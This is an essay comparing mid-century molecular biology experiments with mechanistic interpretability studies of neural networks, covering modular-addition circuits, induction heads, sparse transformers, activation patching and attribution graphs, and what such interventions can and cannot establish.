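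Two methods can check each other only if they fail for different reasons. Beljanski and Tissières both found that poly-A produced nothing, but they had collected the product with the same acid. Ochoa's laboratory, where Beljanski had spent a year, eventually precipitated the protein another way and detected the chains of lysine that the acid had left in solution.

Independent checks improve accuracy more than speed. Nirenberg would have been no slower without Khorana's confirmation. But a check saves time when it stops people from pursuing a wrong idea, as the amber mutants did for those looking for a repressor made of RNA.

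### The people

Nirenberg thought there were perhaps five or six experts on nucleic acid chemistry in the world when he began. Two of them, Leon Heppel and Maxine Singer, worked at the NIH. Nobody sold the RNAs Nirenberg needed, but Heppel kept samples from years of experiments in his freezers and gave him some. Gordon Tomkins, who ran Nirenberg's section, received manuscripts from many laboratories and spread the news by word of mouth. Nirenberg remembered him asking, "Do you want to hear about a beautiful experiment?"

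Still, researchers in this small field missed much of each other's work. Hoagland and Zamecnik found transfer RNA without having heard of Crick's adaptors. Hardly anyone noticed Pardee's suggestion of short-lived templates. Nirenberg wrote in his memoir that he learned of the year Beljanski had lost on poly-A only long after the code was complete. The RNA Tie Club included some of the cleverest people interested in the code, but none of them deduced it.

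Nirenberg's own account supports competition as a cause. He said that competing with Ochoa made him more focused and that he accomplished far more than he would have without him. But for three years the two laboratories duplicated much of each other's work, and Nirenberg's group worked out the order of the bases in most codons after Ochoa had given up. Jacob and Monod worked out the operon by cooperating.

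Newcomers made some of the most important discoveries. Nirenberg had never worked on protein synthesis, and Gilbert came from physics. They may have been more willing to try what specialists thought hopeless. Nirenberg believed that he could have done the work only at the NIH, where he didn't need to apply for a grant, because nobody would have given one to a person with no experience in the field. But Monod had been studying adaptation for two decades by 1961, and the newcomers who worked on theory did no better than anyone else. Searls quotes a 1954 letter in which Gamow passes on a proposal from the physicist Edward Teller that two bases and the size of the preceding amino acid together determine the next one. This proposal was also wrong.

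### Luck

Nirenberg and Matthaei were lucky that poly-U was among the RNAs they tried and that Michael Sela was in the laboratory downstairs. The high magnesium in their extract may have been a third piece of luck, since it presumably let ribosomes read poly-U without a start signal. *How Do We Know?*, from a Macmillan biology textbook, reports that Khorana's group adjusted the magnesium, among other things, to get this effect.

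For the 1961 experiment, Nirenberg and Matthaei prepared their extract in a buffer with 0.01 moles of magnesium acetate per litre, several times the free magnesium in a living cell, so the chemistry of the story is plausible. But the concentration was probably deliberate, because before Matthaei arrived, Nirenberg had systematically varied the amount of every component to make the extract produce as much protein as possible. If the story is right, they were lucky that conditions chosen for natural RNA also suited an RNA without a start signal. They could not have planned this, because nobody knew yet how ribosomes find the start of a protein. In his memoir, Nirenberg does not count magnesium among his lucky breaks.

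Luck probably affected who found the first codon, and in which month, more than whether anyone would find it. At least three laboratories had thought of using synthetic RNA, and Ochoa's had a large stock of it. Luck in May 1961 also can't explain why the next five years went well.

### Where the same people were fast and slow

The best evidence comes from scientists who were slow on one question and then fast on another, or who sped up on the same question. Their talent and habits of reasoning can hardly have changed much in between.

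| Who | Slow | Fast | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crick and Brenner | Deducing the code from theory, 1953 to 1961 | Showing that it is read in threes, 1961 | They could combine mutations in a virus and see at once whether a gene worked |
| Monod | Explaining induction, 1940 to 1957 | The operon, 1957 to 1961 | Matings put two versions of a gene into one cell |
| Nirenberg | Penicillinase, 1959 to 1960 | The first codon, 1961 | The RNA was simpler and the signal far stronger |
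| Nirenberg's group | The order of bases, 1961 to 1964 | The order of bases, 1964 to 1966 | It could test one triplet at a time |

The first row fits poorly with Platt's explanation. Crick argued as rigorously about comma-free codes in 1956 as about the reading frame in 1961, but he was wrong in 1956 because he could not test his premises.

The last row is the cleanest comparison, because even the question was the same. ChemistryViews reports that Crick and Brenner expected biologists to solve the rest of the code within a year. The work took more than five, because it was hard to make RNA with its bases in a chosen order. Nirenberg's group tried several ways of finding the order of the bases in each codon and failed, even though it had the extracts, the filters, the experts down the corridor and, for most of that time, a fierce rival. Progress resumed only when Nirenberg and Leder developed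 their binding test.

Ptashne's career shows the opposite change, from fast to slow. Within a few years, he and Nancy Hopkins isolated the lambda repressor and showed that it binds DNA. He then spent about two decades on the switch that the repressor controls. The repressor turned out to bind several operators, to help other copies of itself bind, and to switch a gene on as well as off. Researchers found the DNA loops between distant repressors only years later. Ptashne had more tools than in 1967, but he was asking how several parts act together and how strongly.

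Able people were indispensable because someone had to invent each new test. But the same people made little progress until they could change or supply one part by itself and see the result clearly. Of the proposed causes, being able to run such tests has the most support. Once they could, the work went faster still because the answer was finite and trials were easy to run, and competition may have helped a little. The table has only a few cases, all successful, so it cannot show how often a good test fails to produce an answer.

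These findings suggest the following conditions, which researchers could check in another system:

- They can change, remove or supply one part at a time, and its effect is much the same whatever surrounds it.
- The change produces an effect many times larger than the ordinary variation between trials.
- Before an experiment, they can name at least two explanations and say which result would rule out each.
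- A trial is cheap enough for them to test every candidate part within a year or so.
- They have a list, fixed in advance, that tells them how much is still unexplained.
- A second method, whose errors have different causes, gives the same answer.
- An explanation found in one case also holds, with little change, in cases they did not use to find it.

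## Small neural networks whose mechanism has been worked out

Small networks that do one simple task come closest to meeting these conditions. Researchers can change any number inside such a network, leave everything else unchanged, and check the result on every possible input. In a few cases they have explained the computation well enough to predict what happens when they remove a part.

### Adding on a clock

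In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained how a small transformer adds modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. Hours on a clock add the same way, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The group trained a single-layer network on 30 per cent of them and tested it on the rest.

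For a long time the network got the training sums right and most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it got almost all of the others right too. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

The method Nanda and colleagues found in the weights can be pictured on a clock face with 113 numbers. Each step is 360/113 ≈ 3.186 degrees, so 50 is at 159.3 degrees and 80 is at 254.9. Adding these angles gives 414.2 degrees, which is a full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the position of 17. The network uses several such clocks. On clock k each step is k times as large, so the number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and 2π is a full turn. The network the group studied most closely used five clocks, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which are called its key frequencies.

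The first weights turn each input into a sine and a cosine for each clock: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention heads and the neurons (simple units that output zero unless their combined input is positive) then approximately carry out two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last weights give every possible answer c a score. On each clock the score is

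cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

and the network adds up the five clocks. The answer with the highest total wins.

For 50 + 80 and c = 17, a+b−c is 113, which is a whole number of turns on every clock, so each cosine is 1. If the clocks are weighted equally, the total is 5. For c = 18 the total is 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97 = −1.97.

A single clock would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. On clock 14, eight steps make almost exactly one turn, so 9 and 25 score 0.998 where 17 scores 1. When the scores from all the clocks are added, 9 and 25 total only about 1.4, and the closest wrong answers are 1 and 33, with about 2.6.

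### Removing the frequencies

To test whether the network depends on the sines and cosines in its weights, the group removed them and measured the change in the loss, a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the correct answer. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had apparently been making the network's predictions worse.

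The group then examined the activity of the neurons, one step earlier in the network. Ten patterns of activity carry the five sines and five cosines. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the loss from giving all 113 answers the same probability (ln 113 ≈ 4.73). Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and the other 79 fitted less well. Replacing all 433 with their formulas left the accuracy unchanged.

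Knowing the frequencies also let the group explain the jump. They measured how much saved copies of the network from earlier in training relied on the five clocks. The mechanism had grown gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on new sums stayed flat. Performance jumped afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. The jump depended on weight decay, a rule that keeps shrinking the weights, or on something similar.

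Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a jump would come. Later researchers explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, this account correctly predicted that a network can also "ungrok". The review still treats grokking as the most complete demonstration of this way of tracking a mechanism during training.

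### A second way to add

The explanation of modular addition did not hold for all other small networks that add, whereas the codon table held almost unchanged in other species. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. Some used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong's group calls the Clock, and others used a different method, which it calls the Pizza.

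A Pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 + 3, 11 + 2 and 7 + 6 all give 1. The midpoints of these pairs lie on one line through the centre, which runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Each answer has its own line, so the line nearest the midpoint gives the answer. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

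The midpoint of a and b is at the angle w(a+b)/2, or directly opposite. Doubling the angle removes this ambiguity, and neurons can do it with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor makes the score depend on the difference between the two inputs, and is zero when they are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10.

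Zhong and colleagues could therefore distinguish the two methods by testing whether a network's accuracy depended on the difference between a and b. When they reduced a suspected Pizza network to one of its circles, its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent of the sums right, because each circle worked at differences where others failed. A Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference in this way. In the reduced Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in scores and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

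Which method a network learned depended on its design. The Clock requires multiplication, which attention can provide, while the Pizza needs only absolute values. When the group weakened the attention or made the network wider, the Pizza became more common. Some networks seemed to mix the two. By the group's strict criterion, only 34 per cent of one-layer networks and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the group left for later study.

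McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure. They compare it to finding a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7, it is 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves 10 when divided by 13, it is 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. The clocks do something similar but approximate. For 50 + 80, clock 14 gives high scores to 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33, which are eight apart. Each of the other clocks gives high scores to a different set, and only 17 scores high on all five. They found this pattern in both kinds of network, with up to four layers. The number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicted.

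This unification is valid but leaves out some detail. The lactose and arabinose genes of *E. coli* also do the same thing, in that each set responds to its own sugar, but destroying the regulator has opposite effects on the two sets. Similarly, knowing the shared procedure would not be enough to predict that only one of the networks fails on opposite numbers.

### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism in language models copies from earlier text. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a good guess for the next token is "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" the first time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers produce this guess.

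The first head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" also contains the information that "cat" came before it. The second head, the induction head, works from the latest token, the second "cat". It finds the earlier position where the copied information matches "cat", which is the position of "sat", and makes "sat" more likely as the next token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

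Olsson's group had already traced this mechanism in networks with two layers of attention heads and no neurons. In 2022 it proposed that induction heads are the main reason language models predict better as a text goes on, an ability called in-context learning. The group followed 34 transformers through training and removed single heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed during the same short period in which the ability improved sharply. When the group changed a network's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. In small networks, removing the heads greatly reduced the ability. The group called its evidence for large models mainly correlational.

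In large models it also had to define induction heads by their behaviour. A head counts as an induction head if, on a random sequence that repeats, it attends to the right earlier position and makes the right token more likely. A head could pass this test but work by a different mechanism. Jacob and Monod likewise knew the repressor only by its effects for years.

Later experiments strengthened part of the case. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from models of three sizes and tested them on artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. Because the sequences were artificial, the experiment does not show how much of ordinary in-context learning depends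 on induction heads.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used a simplified task and a modified transformer to study how induction heads form. Training could change the weights in many directions, but they proved that it stays within 19 dimensions and found that only three of these account for the induction head. The time until the head appears grows roughly with the square of the input's length. Nanda and colleagues had no such rule for the timing of grokking.

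### Networks trained to be readable

In an ordinary network, almost every neuron connects to almost everything in the neighbouring layers, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network rather than the way they analysed it. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest networks.

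The researchers wrote twenty simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, an automatic procedure searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do the task with every other part held at its average activity. These circuits were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

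One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. An attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

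A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and another checks whether the average is above a threshold. The average is an unreliable measure of nesting, because two open brackets among forty tokens give the same value as one among twenty. Gao and colleagues predicted that the network would close a very long nested list with too few brackets, and that a stray bracket in an earlier comment would make it close a simple list with too many. Both errors occurred in the complete network. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability.

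This is close to what Jacob and colleagues did when they predicted the effects of a damaged operator. The researchers used a diagram to predict a failure that nobody had seen, then observed it. However, they examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The bracket circuit is also more complicated than it sounds. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the description omits add another 1,217.

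Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary networks of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect the method to explain the most capable models completely.

### What followed in 2026

A replication from February 2026, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse networks usually have smaller circuits, but found that searching for the smallest circuit can give misleading results. One test used a nonsensical task in which the correct word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. A sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts.

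Another test used sentences with two names, in which the final "him" or "her" had to match the first name. The search used only sentences whose names differed in gender, so a circuit could also succeed by producing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits it found did this, and failed when both names had the same gender. The complete network was right in 81 per cent of those cases, so it must have worked differently.

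A reduced system, like the magnesium-rich cell extracts, can do things that the intact one does not. The replication set the removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had held them at their averages, and this difference may have made the replication's circuits less faithful. Its criticism applies to the search for circuits, not to sparse training. It also does not apply to the bracket predictions, because Gao and colleagues tested them on the complete network.

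In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights instead of circuits. They removed a weight, recorded where the network's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least three quarters of the damage from removing it, and restoring it only everywhere else undid at most a quarter. The table gives the share of non-zero weights whose rules passed reliably across ten fresh samples of text.

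| Network | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse network | 15% |
| Sparse network trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary network trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes far more weights readable, but about 85 per cent of the non-zero weights in the best network still have no reliable rule, like the blanks in an unfinished codon table. Where a rule exists, it describes only when the weight matters, not what it contributes.

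Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from an ordinary network instead of training a sparse one. They approximate the table of weights between two layers by the product of two tables that consist mostly of zeros. This creates intermediate units that each read from a few inputs and write to a few outputs, and that researchers can remove one by one. The group tried this on single tables in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, which has about 27 billion parameters. Its circuits needed fewer connections than those from competing methods. In the much smaller GPT-2, the group replaced all 48 main tables at once, after readjusting the remaining numbers. Fewer connections make a circuit easier to inspect, but they do not guarantee that anyone can explain it.

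### What the researchers chose in advance

Nanda and colleagues chose a task with well-understood mathematics, so they could recognise a trigonometric identity when they found one. Nobody could have recognised the codon table this way, because its assignments follow from no known formula. Nanda and colleagues also used a single-layer network, left out a common normalisation step, and trained with strong weight decay, without which the trigonometric solution might never have replaced the memorised one. The result is as complete as a codon table, since one formula covers all 12,769 sums, but it describes only one network.

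The circuits for quotation marks and brackets are more like the operon, because each is a small diagram that predicts the effects of damage, and each new task needs its own investigation. Delbrück and the Paris group also chose simple systems, but phages and bacteria already existed, so their findings were true of something in nature. Gao and colleagues built networks that would be easy to read, so they had to test whether ordinary networks work the same way. They trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their activations. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary network became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar attempt on a second task had a weaker effect.

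Induction heads depended least on such choices. Researchers first understood them in very small networks, but Olsson and colleagues found heads that behave the same way in every multi-layer language model they examined. Nobody had designed those models to contain them.

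## Interventions on language models as decisive experiments

Olsson's group could remove attention heads more than 50,000 times because removing one takes only a small change to a program. Researchers with full access to a language model can read and change every activation and repeat a run exactly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this level of access and control as "simply not possible in biological systems". If a researcher repeats a run and changes only one activation, that change must have caused any difference in the output.

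### Removing an activity and transplanting one

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field's methods into those that only observe a network and those that change something in it. Observation alone can mislead, because a network may contain information that it never uses. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, even though the pond makes no use of that information.

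The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a part's contribution. The researcher runs the model on a sentence, then runs it again with one part's output replaced by a constant, and lets the later layers recalculate. If the answer gets much worse, the model was relying on that part. The result can depend on the constant. Suppose a part's output always lies between 9 and 11. Later layers may depend on its being about 10, so setting it to zero could disrupt them even if the variation between 9 and 11 carried no information. Using the part's average output avoids this problem and removes only what varies from one input to another.

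Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Millière and Buckner explain it with two prompts. The researcher first runs the model on "The capital of France is", which it completes with "Paris", and stores all the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", which it completes with "Berlin". Finally, the researcher runs the Germany prompt again, but replaces the activation of one part of the model with the stored one from the France prompt. If the answer changes to "Paris", that part carries information that helps determine the answer.

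This doesn't yet show whether the part represents the country or already represents the answer. Patching the same activation into "The main language of Germany is" could distinguish the two. If the activation represents the country, the model should answer "French", but if it represents the answer, "Paris" should become more likely.

The table compares these methods with the Paris group's experiments.

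| Experiment | What changes | What stays the same | What a clear effect rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation in the i gene | One gene | The other genes | The gene plays no part in control |
| Partial diploid with a working i gene added | The cell gains a second version of the gene | The defective gene and its neighbours | The gene controls only the DNA it is on |
| Ablation | One part's output becomes a constant | The input, the weights and all earlier calculations | The model does not use the part for this task |
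| Activation patching | One part's output comes from another input | The input, the weights and all earlier calculations | The part carries nothing relevant that differs between the inputs |

### Twenty-six attention heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used such experiments to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. Probabilities grow exponentially with these scores, so the right name was typically about e^3.56 ≈ 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

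The group worked backwards from the output. It developed path patching to distinguish heads that affect the answer directly from heads that act through others. The method changes what a head sends to one destination but not what it sends elsewhere. Three heads in the later layers had a large direct effect in favour of the right name. They attended mostly to "Mary" and seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. The group tested this by calculating what each head would produce if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five most favoured words more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head.

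The researchers then looked for the heads that direct these three, and for the heads that supply those. In total, they identified 26 heads in seven groups. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, a 2026 paper that lists most of these heads, calls the work one of the earliest and best-known examples of circuit analysis.

| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
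| Negative name movers | 2 | Make "Mary" less likely |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly take over if the name movers are missing |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Duplicate token heads and previous token heads (two groups) | 5 | Detect the repetition directly, or supply the induction heads |

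One of the experiments comes close to Platt's ideal. The heads that detect the repetition send a signal to the S-inhibition heads, and this signal could identify either the repeated name or the place where it first occurred. Wang's group patched in the signal from sentences with different names in the same places. This had less than 8 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the group altered the position information instead, the change had at least 88 per cent of that effect. So the signal mainly contains a position, and the name movers avoid whatever word is there.

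Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict how the model could be made to fail. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

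### When other heads take over

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. To their surprise, the difference between the two names' scores fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had begun to copy the name instead, and the group called the eight most influential of these backup name movers. Anyone who had started with this ablation might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

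Jacob and colleagues deliberately used a spare copy of the i gene in their search for operator mutants, but Wang's group had no list of the backup parts in GPT-2. The group suspected that these backups come from dropout, a training procedure that switches off parts of the network at random and so favours networks that still work without them.

Because of the backups, showing that a circuit can do the task alone does not show that researchers have found everything involved. The 26-head circuit still produced 87 per cent of the normal score difference when everything outside it was held at average values. But if a model had two complete circuits for the same task, either one would work well alone. Researchers who had found only one would discover the omission only by removing it from the complete model and seeing that the model still did the task.

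Wang's group therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the complete model, and compared the results. Twenty-six heads have 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million subsets, so they could test only a sample. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads gave similar results in both. But an automatic search for the worst subsets found some for which the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's normal score difference. These subsets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could explain them.

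The circuit only partly predicts what happens when a part changes. It also leaves out the neurons. Removing all the neuron layers after the first made the model unable to do the task, but the group did not investigate what those layers contribute.

### Swapping Texas for California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

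The group trained a substitute for the model's neurons and traced that instead. The substitute has 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the group then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how active features affect one another and the answer. The strength of each connection is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight, so a feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the next feature's input. The graph for the Dallas prompt contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

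Because the graph describes the substitute model, the group tested the graph's predictions on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. When the group suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model answered with something other than a capital.

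In the most striking test, the group identified California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, then activated them on the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". This resembles Jacob's experiment, in which lactose genes joined to the purine operon responded to purines. In both cases, researchers replaced an intermediate step and the result changed to match.

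The swap is strong evidence that the model did not only memorise a link between Dallas and Austin. But the graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, and the group concluded that the model uses both routes. The group found parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt it studied. Two explanations that an experiment is designed to choose between may therefore both be partly right. The swap also does not measure how much each route normally contributes.

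In another case, the group expected the model to improvise the rhyme at the end of a couplet, but features for "rabbit" and "habit", two possible rhymes for "grab it", were already active at the line break before the second line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" affected the last word only when the group did so at the line break. The group found such planned words in about half of the poems it examined.

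### What the substitute leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published examples from the successes. Neuronpedia describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), measures how well the substitute works. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the substitute's normalised error was 21.7 per cent, where zero would be a perfect copy of the neurons' output. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the error was about 11.5 per cent, yet the substitute running alone predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, in a test that excluded easy cases where the original was very confident.

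The researchers add "error nodes" to the graph to represent whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the graph's output matches the original model's exactly. These nodes influence other parts of the graph, but nothing in the graph explains them. In one prompt, a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes for the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell from the graph why the model refused.

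The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but not how it found the right word. Olsson's group had explained that step with induction heads.

Even where the features are accurate, the substitute may connect them differently from the original model. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* tested this type of substitute on a small artificial network with a known mechanism. The substitute could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of single-step ones that gave the same answers, and the usual training penalty for having many active features made this more likely. If the same happens in Claude, the direct connection from Dallas to Austin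 is more suspect than the path through Texas.

### States the model never enters

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a feature, they usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value. Features in the substitute are normally zero or positive, so these experiments created conditions that do not arise in ordinary use. The California features at least came from a real prompt, though the model would not normally combine them with a question about Dallas.

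Such a result can be misleading even when it matches the prediction. The intervention may produce the expected answer by activating a dormant pathway, a set of connections that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that their explanations still allowed researchers to predict and control the model. That is a good reply if the aim is control, but it does not show how the model reached its original answer.

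The results also depend on how the test is chosen. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried interventions over different ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Within the chosen range, their procedure prevents a change from having indirect effects, so some of the agreement with the graph is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

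### Several explanations that all pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's tests would single out one explanation if researchers could try every candidate. They trained a tiny network, with two layers of three neurons between input and output, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". These methods always give the same answers but use different intermediate steps.

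Méloux's group first found 85 circuits that did the task without mistakes when the rest of the network was removed. Each circuit had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical steps, or about 45,500 in all. The group then started from two possible procedures and looked for neurons that behaved like the procedures' intermediate steps when the group changed them. Both procedures passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements in the network.

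When the group widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

This task may be too easy, because its inputs have only four basic combinations and many incomplete circuits can pass. Networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on several logical tasks at once did have fewer explanations, though the decline stopped being statistically clear after four tasks. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that language models may differ, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

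Biologists had the same difficulty in 1961, when experiments with partial diploids could not show whether the repressor acts on DNA or on the messenger, and they needed other kinds of experiment to find out. Network researchers can already read every activation, so they need new interventions rather than new measurements, or new inputs for which the explanations predict different results. New inputs helped in the February 2026 replication of the work on sparse networks, where sentences with two names of the same gender exposed the faulty pronoun circuits.

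Méloux and colleagues also suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict or control a model. Those who do want one could require an explanation to account for the parts of the model it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test. Choosing the simplest candidate did not leave a single explanation in the paper's experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation.

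*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) again tested GPT-2 small on the sentences with two names, but studied the model's mistakes as well as its successes. The model got 79.7 per cent of the sentences right, compared with the 99.3 per cent that Wang's group had reported. This is probably because Wang's group checked only whether the right name scored higher than the wrong one, so an answer that was neither name did not count as a mistake. A circuit that explains why the model prefers one name to the other does not necessarily explain why it sometimes chooses a different word.

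## Whether neural networks have discrete units

The scientists who deciphered the genetic code knew from chemistry which bases and amino acids they had to match. Researchers who study neural networks have no comparable list of meaningful parts.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call the feature the fundamental unit of a network's representations, but the term is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. A feature could be any function of the input, a property that people can understand, or a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last definition, though they admitted it is slightly circular.

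### Why single neurons are not the units

Neurons are the obvious candidates for discrete units, because they are separate and easy to count. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for over 100 features in seven language models. In the middle layers they found neurons that seemed to respond to a single property, such as whether a text is Python code. But many neurons in the early layers were polysemantic, meaning they responded to many unrelated things. The models represented the phrase "social security" with a combination of such neurons.

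Elhage's group explains this by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons as overlapping patterns of activity. Suppose that a network has only two numbers in which to store three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

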